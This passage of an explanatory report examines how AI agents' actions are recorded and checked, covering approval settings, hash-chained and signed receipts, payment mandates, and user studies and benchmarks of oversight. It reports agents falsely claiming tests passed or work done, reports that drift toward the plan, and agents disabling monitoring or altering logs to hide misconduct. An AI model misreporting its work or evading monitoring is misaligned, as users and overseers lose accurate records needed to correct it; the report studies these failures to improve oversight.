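| Allow low-risk actions | Anything that OpenAI's system rates as low-risk, unless another policy forbids it |
| Allow all actions | Any action the app supports |

The user picks the setting, but under the third one OpenAI decides which actions need further review. An action may need it if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is difficult to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an email, making a purchase, and creating, editing or deleting a file, so all of Ana's errands might qualify. ChatGPT may also refuse some actions without showing a request, in which case the user needs a notification that the errand didn't happen.

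Users can define some exceptions themselves. In Keverenge's example, a Dot with a standing instruction to watch an internet bill could report a price rise and look for a better deal. This works for problems the user can foresee, but Ana probably wouldn't have thought to write a rule about lost bus times.

OpenAI's wording suggests that the Dot itself judges what is relevant enough to send in a proactive text. That is the weakest arrangement for reporting mistakes, because an agent can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. Ana's agent told her that everything was done, so it would have had no reason to text her about the second scarf. Fixed rules in the surrounding software would be more dependable in cases like hers. They could trigger a notification when the agent orders the same item twice, when a total is higher than the user expected to pay, or when an edit that was supposed to add something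 removes text.

Users can also change what an agent asks permission for without quite meaning to. ChatGPT's approval card may offer to allow both the current action and future low-risk actions through the same account. For some personal accounts it offers "Always allow", though not for actions that need an additional safety review. People see these buttons in the middle of a task, when they most want the requests to stop, and one tap can determine what the agent asks about for months. A weekly summary could list the permissions the user granted this way, with a button to withdraw each one.

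## Can the record itself be trusted?

When Ana's agent told her everything was done, it left out the second scarf and the missing bus time. A notification or summary written from that message would leave them out too. Software outside the model can keep a fuller record, and cryptography can expose later changes to it. But cryptography can't reveal actions that were never recorded, and an authentic record may still describe a mistake.

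### What agents leave out of their own accounts

The closing messages that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied came from 5,851 coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls, and mentioned about one action in eleven. The researchers call the missing share *omission*:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions that the message mentions ÷ all logged actions)

Each claim in the message can account for at most one action. Suppose Ana's agent made 20 tool calls. Five were consequential, and the other 15 only read information, such as the dentist's free slots. Its message made four claims, so its omission is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8 for all 20 calls, but 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 for the five consequential ones.

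The average omission score in the study was 0.906, but a high score isn't a fault in itself. Sessions had a median of 59 actions, and messages had a median of four claims. A message that covered everything would be as long as the log, and nobody needs a sentence about every file the agent opened. However, the score gives every action the same weight, so the £40 order left out of Ana's message counts no more than any of the 15 harmless reads it also left out.

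Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked a language model to infer from each message what kinds of action the agent had taken. The model scored 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong guesses. Much of the low score is due to the messages' brevity. If a message made four claims about a session of 59 actions, a reader who correctly inferred one action from each claim would score only 0.13.

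A short message was not a sign of trouble either, since omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Nearly a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass", and these are the claims a reader most needs to check. In one session, the agent made that claim after searching the test files without running any tests. In another, it claimed to have created a request to merge code, but the log contained only commands for looking at existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log checked. If Ana's agent wrote "your mother knows the new time", the software could point out that the log shows only a sent email.

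### Reports that drift towards the plan

A closing message can also describe the work the agent planned instead of the work it did. For example, a coding agent that planned to edit a file and run the tests might only edit the file, then report, "I edited the file and ran the tests."

To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the longest common subsequence, the same calculation that produces a diff, to find how much of the report's sequence of actions appears in the plan and how much appears in the log. Both reported actions are in the plan, in the same order, so the plan scores 2/2 = 1. Only the edit is in the log, so the log scores 1/2. The difference, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, is positive, so this report is closer to the plan than to the log.

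Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median report was as close to the plan as to the log, and 39 per cent were closer to the plan. Reports shifted towards the plan as agents departed further from it. They were typically closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, but usually closer to the plan when it had departed furthest. The score for any one session is rough because each message contains so few claims, but the pattern held when the researchers allowed for the lengths of the three records.

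The data don't show why this happens, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't conclude that the agents meant to mislead anyone. A model may simply use its plan as an outline for the summary. The effect is inconvenient for the user because a message is most likely to resemble the plan when the agent has done something else. The messages didn't become less complete, though. The language model could recover about the same share of the log whether or not the agent had kept to its plan.

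The researchers also hoped to measure how often the claims were unsupported. They had a language model compare claims with the log, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67 per cent of those claims and the human coder 36 per cent. The two agreed on 55 of the 99, which gives a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts. The 36 per cent doesn't estimate how often claims are supported in general either, because they chose the sample to cover different kinds of verdict. The step that extracted plans from the agents' text passed its own check, so this problem doesn't affect the finding about drift.

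The failed check is a reason for companies to be cautious about using one model to check another's reports. The checking model credited the agent in 37 cases where the human did not, and made the opposite error in only 7.

All of these sessions involved coding agents, and 83 per cent came from one product, Claude Code. A message about four household errands might well cover a larger share of the work.

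Some self-reports are false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a monitoring tool and then told its user that it hadn't.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The simplest remedy is to rely on the log of tool calls, which software writes without asking the model what it did.

The agent must not be able to edit the record. Some of OpenAI's models tried to conceal misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). If Ana's agent can edit any file on her laptop, the log should be kept elsewhere, such as on a server where the recording software can add entries but the agent's tools can't change them.

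That protects the log from the agent, but not from an employee of the agent's maker or from an intruder on the server.

### Linking the entries

A *hash chain* makes such changes easier to detect. Each new entry includes a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the entry's content. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | What it records | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
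|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:14 Scarf ordered, £40 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 08:16 Scarf ordered, £40 | 7c1e | b05d |
| 3 | 08:18 Travel document edited | b05d | 41f8 |

Suppose somebody wants to hide the duplicate and rewrites entry 2:

| Entry | What it records | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:14 Scarf ordered, £40 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | **08:16 Order status checked** | 7c1e | **e92a** |
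| 3 | 08:18 Travel document edited | b05d | 41f8 |

Entry 3 still contains b05d, but entry 2 now produces e92a. A program that checks the chain will find the break between them. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a break, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e.

But a careful forger could also replace b05d with e92a in entry 3, which repairs the link and gives entry 3 a new hash, perhaps 0d63. Because there is no entry 4, the whole chain is now consistent. Only someone who had kept a copy of the old final hash, 41f8, could tell that anything had changed. Removing entry 3 would leave a shorter chain that also passes the check.

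### Signing the entries

A digital signature stops most people from repairing the chain in this way. The signer uses a private key to produce signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a format in which software running beside the agent signs every entry, including the hash of the previous one. A forger without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the altered entry or for any repaired entry after it.

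In an example from Sahu's proposal, somebody changes the user's name in the first of two log entries from "alice" to "mallory". The checking program then reports a bad signature on line 1 and a broken link on line 2. It needs only the entries and the public key, so it works without an internet connection or help from the company that wrote the log.

The company has the private key, though, so it can rewrite an old entry and sign everything from that point again, or sign a record of events that never happened. A thief who steals the key can do the same. The time in each entry comes from the clock on the signer's computer, which may be wrong. The user also has to get the public key from a trustworthy place, because an impostor could sign a false log with their own key and every signature would pass.

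To detect missing final entries, Sahu proposes a signed statement of the log's entry count and last hash, which someone outside the company should hold. If Ana's statement from Tuesday lists 812 entries and the log has 809 on Friday, at least three are missing. The proposal doesn't require this statement because some users of the format may not be able to reach an outside party.

### A receipt signed by the shop

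Figuera objects that all these methods leave the agent's side in charge of its own record. Figuera's alternative, called Sello, has the service that receives an action sign the receipt. The paper compares this with the work of notaries, who witness an agreement without being a party to it. For Ana's scarf, it would work like this:

1. The agent gives the shop a token that shows it may act for Ana. The token contains a public key for encrypting messages to her. The issuer has signed the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.
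2. The shop places the order and writes a receipt. It encrypts the receipt so that only Ana can read it, and signs the result.
3. The shop publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log. Independent witnesses sign the state of that log from time to time, which would expose a later change or deletion.
4. Ana's software looks up the receipts that match her token, checks the shop's signatures and decrypts the contents.

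The agent's maker doesn't have the shop's private key, so it can't forge these receipts. If the maker's log contains one order and the shop has signed receipts for two, Ana has good evidence that the log is incomplete. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about half a millisecond, not counting the time to send it to the public log, and each receipt was under half a kilobyte.

Sello can't produce a receipt if the agent never contacts a service, such as when it deletes a file on Ana's own computer. It also doesn't guarantee that she gets every receipt. A log operator could return ten receipts when there were twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Ana could reduce that risk by searching several logs, if the services had published their receipts in more than one. If she loses her private key, she can't read any of her old receipts.

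Figuera assumes that at least one of the services involved is honest. In a refund dispute, the shop has a stake in what the receipt shows, so Ana would also want her bank's record of the payments.

The largest obstacle is that services have to take part. Figuera says no services have adopted Sello as of 2026, and admits that they have little reason to start. For now, Ana can use the shop's confirmation emails instead. They lack Sello's protections, but they come from the shop rather than the agent's maker.

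### Tying a claim to its evidence

Agents also make claims about what they have read. Suppose Ana asks whether she can return the second scarf. The agent replies that returns are free for 30 days and cites the shop's returns page. The log shows that the agent opened the page. But the page may support a different claim, or the shop may have changed it since.

In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a receipt that identifies the exact words of the claim in the agent's answer, the exact passage in the source, the version of that source, and the sequence of steps that led to the answer. A hash covers all four, so replacing any of them produces a mismatch.

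The system detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions the researchers tried, such as attaching evidence from one claim or run to another. In tests that moved a receipt to a different claim, the full system caught 99 per cent. An ordinary citation with a separate log caught 18 per cent, and adding a shared reference number for the run raised that to 23 per cent. The full system wrongly rejected about 0.3 per cent of valid receipts.

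These results show that the evidence matches what the agent recorded, but not that it supports the claim. The system's simplest test of support looks for shared words. A page that reads "Returns are not free for 30 days" would pass as support for "Returns are free for 30 days" because it contains every word of the claim. In a smaller trial, the system rejected all 144 receipts with damaged links or missing evidence, but the shared-word test accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had written to exploit it.

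On 384 pairs that people had judged independently, a stricter test that also checks for conflicts between claim and passage accepted 7 per cent of the unsupported claims, compared with 32 per cent for the test based on shared words. On types of error not used in tuning, the stricter test accepted 9 per cent.

Hu and colleagues assume that the software recording the agent's steps is trustworthy. If that software is faulty or under an attacker's control, the receipt will tie the claim firmly to a false record.

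### A true record of a wrong action

Ana's agent could not have learned from any of this that she wanted one scarf. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) point out in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent can be who it claims to be, stay within its permissions, and still act against its user's wishes. For example, an agent allowed to issue refunds up to a certain amount might issue one that a manager should have seen first.

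Before each action, AgentBound checks it against the agent's permissions, rules the user has written and signed, and the website's description of what the action does. If the answers differ, it applies the strictest one. The receipt identifies the exact version of every rule involved, so an outsider can repeat the decision later and see whether the result is the same.

For Ana's second scarf, the outsider would learn only that the software had correctly applied her limit of £50 per order.

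The table shows how three kinds of record would cope with different faults. "Signed chain" means a hash chain that the agent's maker signs.

| Fault | Log outside the model | Signed chain | Receipts signed by services |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's message leaves out an order | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveal it |
| An intruder without the key rewrites an old order | No | Reveals it | Reveal it, if the shop issued a receipt |
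| The agent's maker rewrites an old order and signs the chain again | No | Only if someone kept an earlier hash | Reveal it, if the shop issued a receipt |
| The recording software misses an order | No | No | Reveal it, if the shop issued a receipt |
| Ana wanted one scarf and the agent bought two | Only by comparison with her request | Only by comparison with her request | Only by comparison with her request |

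### Competing drafts for agent receipts

Software can check another company's receipts only if it supports their format, and many formats exist. Sahu's proposal lists seven others from 2026 that link or sign records of agents' actions, and *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes another.

These proposals are all Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. Each one includes a notice to cite it only as work in progress. xkumakichi's expires on 3 January 2027 and Sahu's on 17 February. Two of the versions on Sahu's list date from March and April 2026, so they have already expired unless newer versions have replaced them. Even so, Sahu reports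 that commercial software for Macs already produces receipts in the format.

The drafts differ on who should sign. In Sahu's draft, software running beside the agent signs. In xkumakichi's, the agent signs, and whoever gave it the job can add a second signature. Another draft on Sahu's list puts an independent custodian in charge of the log.

According to xkumakichi, two valid signatures don't show that both parties saw everything in the receipt, that the agent did the job correctly, or that the parties weren't colluding. The person or program adding the second signature should at least check that the receipt describes a job it gave the agent. It may refuse to sign, and the receipt then remains valid with one signature.

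xkumakichi also warns that a hash doesn't hide content that somebody could guess. Suppose a receipt contains only a hash of the time of Ana's dental appointment. Someone who knows the day and how the software writes times could hash every possible slot until one matched.

Even the hash chain has more than one version. Two programs can store the same entry with its fields in a different order, which gives it a different hash. Most of the drafts avoid this by converting the entry to a standard form before hashing it, so every program has to do the conversion identically. Sahu instead hashes the previous line exactly as the signer wrote it. The choice matters little to Ana, but an app that collects records from several agents would have to support each method their makers chose.

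### Signed payment mandates

The industry is further along with purchases. In Google's AP2, the user authorises the purchase and the payment in separate signed mandates. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in, explains that each mandate has two stages. An open mandate records the user's conditions before the exact contents of the basket are known, and a closed mandate then authorises a particular amount for the finished basket.

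Ana's open mandates might allow one blue scarf, for up to £40, on her Visa card. Once the agent had filled the basket, the closed mandates would record the shop's exact order and price. In a dispute, her bank could compare the two sets of mandates to see whether the agent had stayed within her conditions.

Whether mandates would have prevented the second order depends on their wording and on who tracks their use. If the open mandate allowed one purchase and a payment company recorded that the agent had used it, the company could refuse the next attempt. If the mandate allowed any order below £50, both orders would go through with valid signatures. A mandate proves only what Ana signed. If the agent misunderstood her and drafted a mandate for two scarves, and she approved it unread, the signed record would be evidence against her.

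Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April. Nawrocki (2026) reports in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that a new version supports purchases made while the user is away, such as buying concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. The FIDO Alliance is using AP2 as a starting point for its own specifications, in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa.

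Mastercard has contributed a companion system called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. It turns the user's authorisation into evidence that a shop, card network or bank can check, and it can show each of them a different part. The shop might see that Ana allowed the purchase of a scarf without seeing her other conditions. Mastercard describes the result as a tamper-proof log, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Sahu warns against calling signed receipts tamper-proof, because signatures expose changes but don't prevent them.

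Card payments may get a common framework too. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip card specifications, has published a draft for payments by agents and asked for comments. It would let the companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised, information they don't routinely share today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

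Mandates cover only two of the five consequential actions from Ana's morning. She would have no signed authorisation for the appointment, the email or the edit to the travel document.

### What a signature offers someone who never checks one

Ana shouldn't have to compare hashes herself. Software can do it for her and alert her only if a check fails. Based on Figuera's measurements, a laptop could verify 100,000 Sello receipts in about 32 seconds.

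It matters who supplies that software. If the agent's maker writes both the log and the app that checks it, the app could show a green tick beside a false entry. A checker from Ana's phone maker, her bank or a consumer group would be more convincing. Sahu's format can produce a web page that contains receipts and checks them when opened. Ana could easily send such a page to a shop, but unless the shop ran its own checker, it would be trusting whoever built the page.

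The tick could mislead Ana. If the word "Verified" appeared beside the second scarf, she might reasonably think the order was correct. Sahu distinguishes between claiming that nobody has altered a log and claiming that it shows everything the agent did, and only the first follows from the signatures. The app could use narrower wording, such as "Example Gifts confirmed this order" or "Unchanged since 8.16 am".

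Signatures would not have prevented any of Ana's problems that morning. Nobody forged anything, and the log contained both orders. An agent's maker with limited time would help her more by saving the old text of the document and checking the shop's order list. After that, signing the receipts takes little extra work, and it becomes valuable if she and the company ever disagree.

Suppose Ana complains in March that the agent ignored her instruction, and the company's log now shows that she asked for two scarves. If she has only the company's app, she can't prove otherwise. If the company emailed her a receipt in December, to an address the agent couldn't open, she has a copy that shows she asked for one. The company could suggest that she had edited the receipt, but if the company signed it, her bank or a court can check that she hasn't.

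## Does reading the record help people catch an agent's mistakes?

A signed receipt could prove what Ana asked for, but somebody still has to notice that her agent did something else. In several experiments, people who were given an agent's finished work and the means to check it missed about half or more of the mistakes, often while feeling sure the work was right. Software that reads the record for the user has had similar trouble. But clearer displays may save time, and people seem to do better when they have a specific question to answer.

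### Mistakes that people missed in an ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a web browser and displays a trace of each task. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list a recipe site's tuna appetisers in a file, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts for the pizza order, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium passes.

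The pizza mistake is the closest to Ana's. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant read and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The log was wrong, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. The participant needed to compare it with the cart, which is why a receipt should show what the shop confirmed.

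In six attempts at the aquarium passes, the agent failed to find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay less. Only two people noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching.

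Many participants focused on the final answer and opened the trace only if something looked odd. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Ana's agent told her that everything was done, and a message like that would have given these participants no reason to open the trace.

The counts describe the person and the agent together, so they don't measure how often people overlook errors. Some participants noticed a problem but couldn't fix it, and one was content with five of the six recipes.

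### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

In the second study, twelve participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first, imagined returning to a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. Alongside the full trace, they saw one of three summaries the researchers had made by hand. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps in order. The *citation* display was a short explanation whose phrases linked to screenshots. The *specification* was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

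| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so only six judgements separate the best display from the worst. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

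The participants' explanations are more persuasive than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. A flowchart of Ana's purchase might read "find the scarf, fill the basket, place the order", which is a sensible way to buy a scarf but would not show the second order.

A specification, which is a checklist of requirements and assumptions, would make the user compare the result with what she wanted. It might list "one blue scarf" as a requirement and "the first order did not go through" as an assumption. Participants particularly liked the assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But the specification took longer to use, and several participants felt lost without the sequence of events. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

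The specification could also repeat the agent's mistakes. When the agent wrongly described a requirement as complete in the trace, the researchers marked it complete in the checklist too. Software that built such a checklist from the agent's descriptions would have the same weakness.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The third study tested a display that linked the specification to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it opened the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

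| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | about −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. This makes it possible to compare effects on seconds, percentages and ratings:

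*g* = correction × (average with new display − average with ordinary trace) ÷ standard deviation

The difference in the time taken to recognise a wrong answer is 229.6 − 270.8 = −41.2 seconds. Dividing this by the combined standard deviation of 61.7 seconds gives −0.67. Correcting for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects changes the figure to −0.65. By the convention the researchers used, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

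Each interval gives the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. For time, it runs from a very large saving to a slight slowdown, so the study suggests, but does not establish, that the display saves time. For accuracy, the interval includes both a large improvement and a moderate decline. For confidence, it only just excludes zero, and the researchers made several such comparisons, so chance could explain that result too.

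The accuracy scores amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers, two of which participants had rejected when using the ordinary trace. The results therefore show no sign that the new display helped people catch more errors.

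Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks made people too confident. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

### Finding a fact is easier than finding a mistake

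Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested a new display that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and files. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two long agent runs, viewing one run in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard. With AgentGUI, they answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly and took 90 seconds per question, compared with 80 per cent and 145 seconds with the dashboard. One score of 50 per cent with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

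The questions were about things like how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, and the researchers gave participants guidance on where to find the answers. Participants didn't have to decide whether the agent had done anything wrong.

If somebody asked Ana how many scarves her agent had ordered, she could probably find the answer in the log within a minute. When she reads the log with no question in mind, she has to think of counting the orders, realise that the second entry is a new purchase, and remember that she wanted only one scarf. A clearer display can still leave her with all of that to do.

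Zhao and colleagues' results are therefore more encouraging for look-ups, which start from a specific question, than for routine review. But none of the eight participants was investigating a real complaint.

### Where people's checks fail

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the steps between looking at an agent's work and finding a mistake in it. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

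The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how well people think they have checked, *behavioural oversight* is what they do to check, and *effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect. For silent defects, the three gave very different pictures:

| Kind of oversight | Measure | Result for silent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained |
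| Behavioural | Any check beyond the compulsory one | 65 of 71 tasks |
| Effective | Defect fixed | 28 of 71 tasks |

One of the programs added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the balance would not be zero as it should be. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

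In 23 of the 71 tasks, people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 they tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the defect. They didn't recognise what the evidence meant in five of those 35 tasks, and fixed the defect in 26 of the other 30. They fixed two more defects by other means.

The eye-tracking glasses did not reliably distinguish careful from careless checking. People's eye movements differed overall between resolved and unresolved tasks, but the differences mostly disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person with themselves. Time was a better sign of careful checking. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

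After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 28 per cent of silent defects before this feedback and 51 per cent afterwards. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds but recognised more of the defects in the second. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap".

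Seeing the agent fail may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, people whose agents usually get things right may be less likely to fix silent defects.

### How developers check agents at work

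The experiments made people check, whereas Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers what they did in their own jobs (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*). The developers set limits for their agents in advance, worked out plans with them and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

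Some reviews were thorough. One developer read and approved every line of important code, because colleagues would ask how it worked. But reviewing was slow, and after each correction the developers felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that they used to cope:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work
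- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the output and explanations for anything odd
- trusting the agent in areas they didn't know well

The first shortcut is risky because agents depart from their plans, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's closing message tends to resemble its plan most when the agent has departed from it. The second would not have helped Ana, because the closest thing she has to a passed test is an order confirmation, and the shop confirmed both orders.

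Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can study everything an agent does and still save time by using it. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company. The interviews took place in mid-2025, so habits may have changed since. The interviews also can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through.

### Can software read the log instead?

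If people lack the time to read a log, another AI model could read it and point out what they need to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test this on software projects. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- SpecGAP gives the model a program and a set of instructions from which the researchers have removed several requirements. The model has to find the choices that the instructions no longer settle.
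- SilentSwap gives the model a program with five changes that contradict its instructions but pass its existing tests. The model has to find all five.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The model sees the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that the user most needed to check.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the original material and then with an *evidence graph*. Software builds the graph without a language model. It divides a session into pieces of evidence, such as a tool call with its result, and gives each piece an identifier. It groups the pieces by what the user asked, what the agent did and how the agent replied. It then groups those units by task and links related tasks. For Ana's gift, the graph would put her request for one scarf, the two order calls and the message that everything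 was done close together, however many other actions came between them in the log.

| Part and score | What the score measures | Best with original material | Best with evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP, semantic F1 | Missing requirements found, with a penalty for wrong suggestions | 0.494 | 0.558 |
| SilentSwap, localization score | Overlap between the lines the model identified and the lines that had changed | 0.560 | 0.708 |
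| FeedbackTrace, verification point alignment | Match with the decision the user needed to check | 0.513 | 0.518 |
| FeedbackTrace, evidence hit rate | Share of sessions where the model cited at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.550 | 0.610 |

All the scores run from 0 to 1. Semantic F1 combines *precision*, the share of the model's suggestions that were right, with *recall*, the share of the missing requirements that it found:

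F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A partial match counts as half a match. Suppose five requirements are missing and the model makes four suggestions, two matching fully and one partly. It earns 2.5 points, so precision is 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625, recall is 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5, and F1 is 0.56, about the same as the best result in the table.

Verification point alignment gives an answer 1 point for the same decision with the same consequences, 0.5 for an incomplete description of that decision, and 0 for anything else. Two other language models judged the answers, and the researchers averaged their scores. GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 0.518. That average includes half points, so the share of sessions in which the model fully identified the decision was lower. One judge gave its answer a full point in 45 of the 100 sessions, and the other did so in 34.

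Real use would be harder because the models were told that every session contained a decision worth checking, and most of Ana's errands won't contain one. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 sessions that needed the user's attention with 50 that didn't. With the evidence graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54 per cent of the sessions that needed attention and 16 per cent of those that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 per cent and 84 per cent, so a user would learn almost nothing from its alerts.

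If 5 errands in 100 needed Ana's attention, GLM-5.3 would flag 2.7 of them (5 × 0.54) and 15.2 of the other 95 (95 × 0.16). She would get about 18 alerts and have a reason to act on fewer than three, and the model would still miss almost half of the errands that needed her attention.

The researchers also examined the FeedbackTrace failures of three models. In every case, the material the model had received contained the evidence for the right answer. A fuller record wouldn't have helped, as with the programmers who looked at proof of a defect and missed it.

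These results probably understate what software can do, because the researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low. In a small demonstration, Sun and colleagues added the graph and a set of review instructions to Codex. Without these additions, Codex reported that its connection to an outside service had passed four checks, but with them it found that the checks had reused a saved response and that it had never contacted the service. The demonstration can't show how often the review would help, because it used only five tasks, based on known failures, and ran each once with the review and once without.

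A narrower check can also be useful. AgentGUI includes a second model that breaks a task into requirements, looks for evidence of each one, and sends the agent back to finish what is missing. In tests with a small model, one such audit raised the completion rate from 44 to 78 per cent, though the scoring covered only whether 15 required files existed. A similar check on Ana's errand would confirm that the agent had ordered a scarf but might miss that it had ordered two.

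Fixed rules would still be more dependable for a duplicate order, and models more useful for mistakes that no rule anticipates.

### Do traces create an illusion of accountability?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps doesn't help people check them effectively and creates "an illusion of accountability". A company can point to a complete trace as proof that its users are in control, even if those users rarely find the errors in it.

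The experiments give this criticism a good deal of support. With both displays in the third study, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. Dissanayake's participants were usually confident when they missed a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues add that asking for a person's final approval doesn't make that person meaningfully responsible for work they don't understand well enough to judge.

A record also helps correct a mistake only if a person or some software examines the record while the mistake can still be undone.

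Traces may still be useful. Participants recognised about half of the wrong answers, and none of these studies included a group without a record, so nobody knows how many they would have caught from the answers alone. All the participants were also judging work that nobody had yet complained about. A person with a disputed payment has a narrower task, and a record can be valuable then even if customers rarely open it, as bank statements are.

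This criticism is strongest against a company that treats the log as a safeguard and blames the user for missing something in it. It is not a reason to stop keeping the log, because no one could investigate a mistake afterwards without it.

Better displays might still help, but companies need to test them by counting the mistakes people catch. Asking people which display they prefer can be misleading. In the second study, participants ranked the ordinary trace as most helpful for checking, but in the third, people using it missed almost half the wrong answers. A display that makes users feel more certain may even do harm if they then stop looking for mistakes.

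*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which reviews ways to support people who oversee agents, likewise treats the quality of oversight as something to measure. It also recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together as a diff, so that the user can judge related actions side by side. Ana would then see both scarf orders on one screen.

### Would ordinary users do better or worse?

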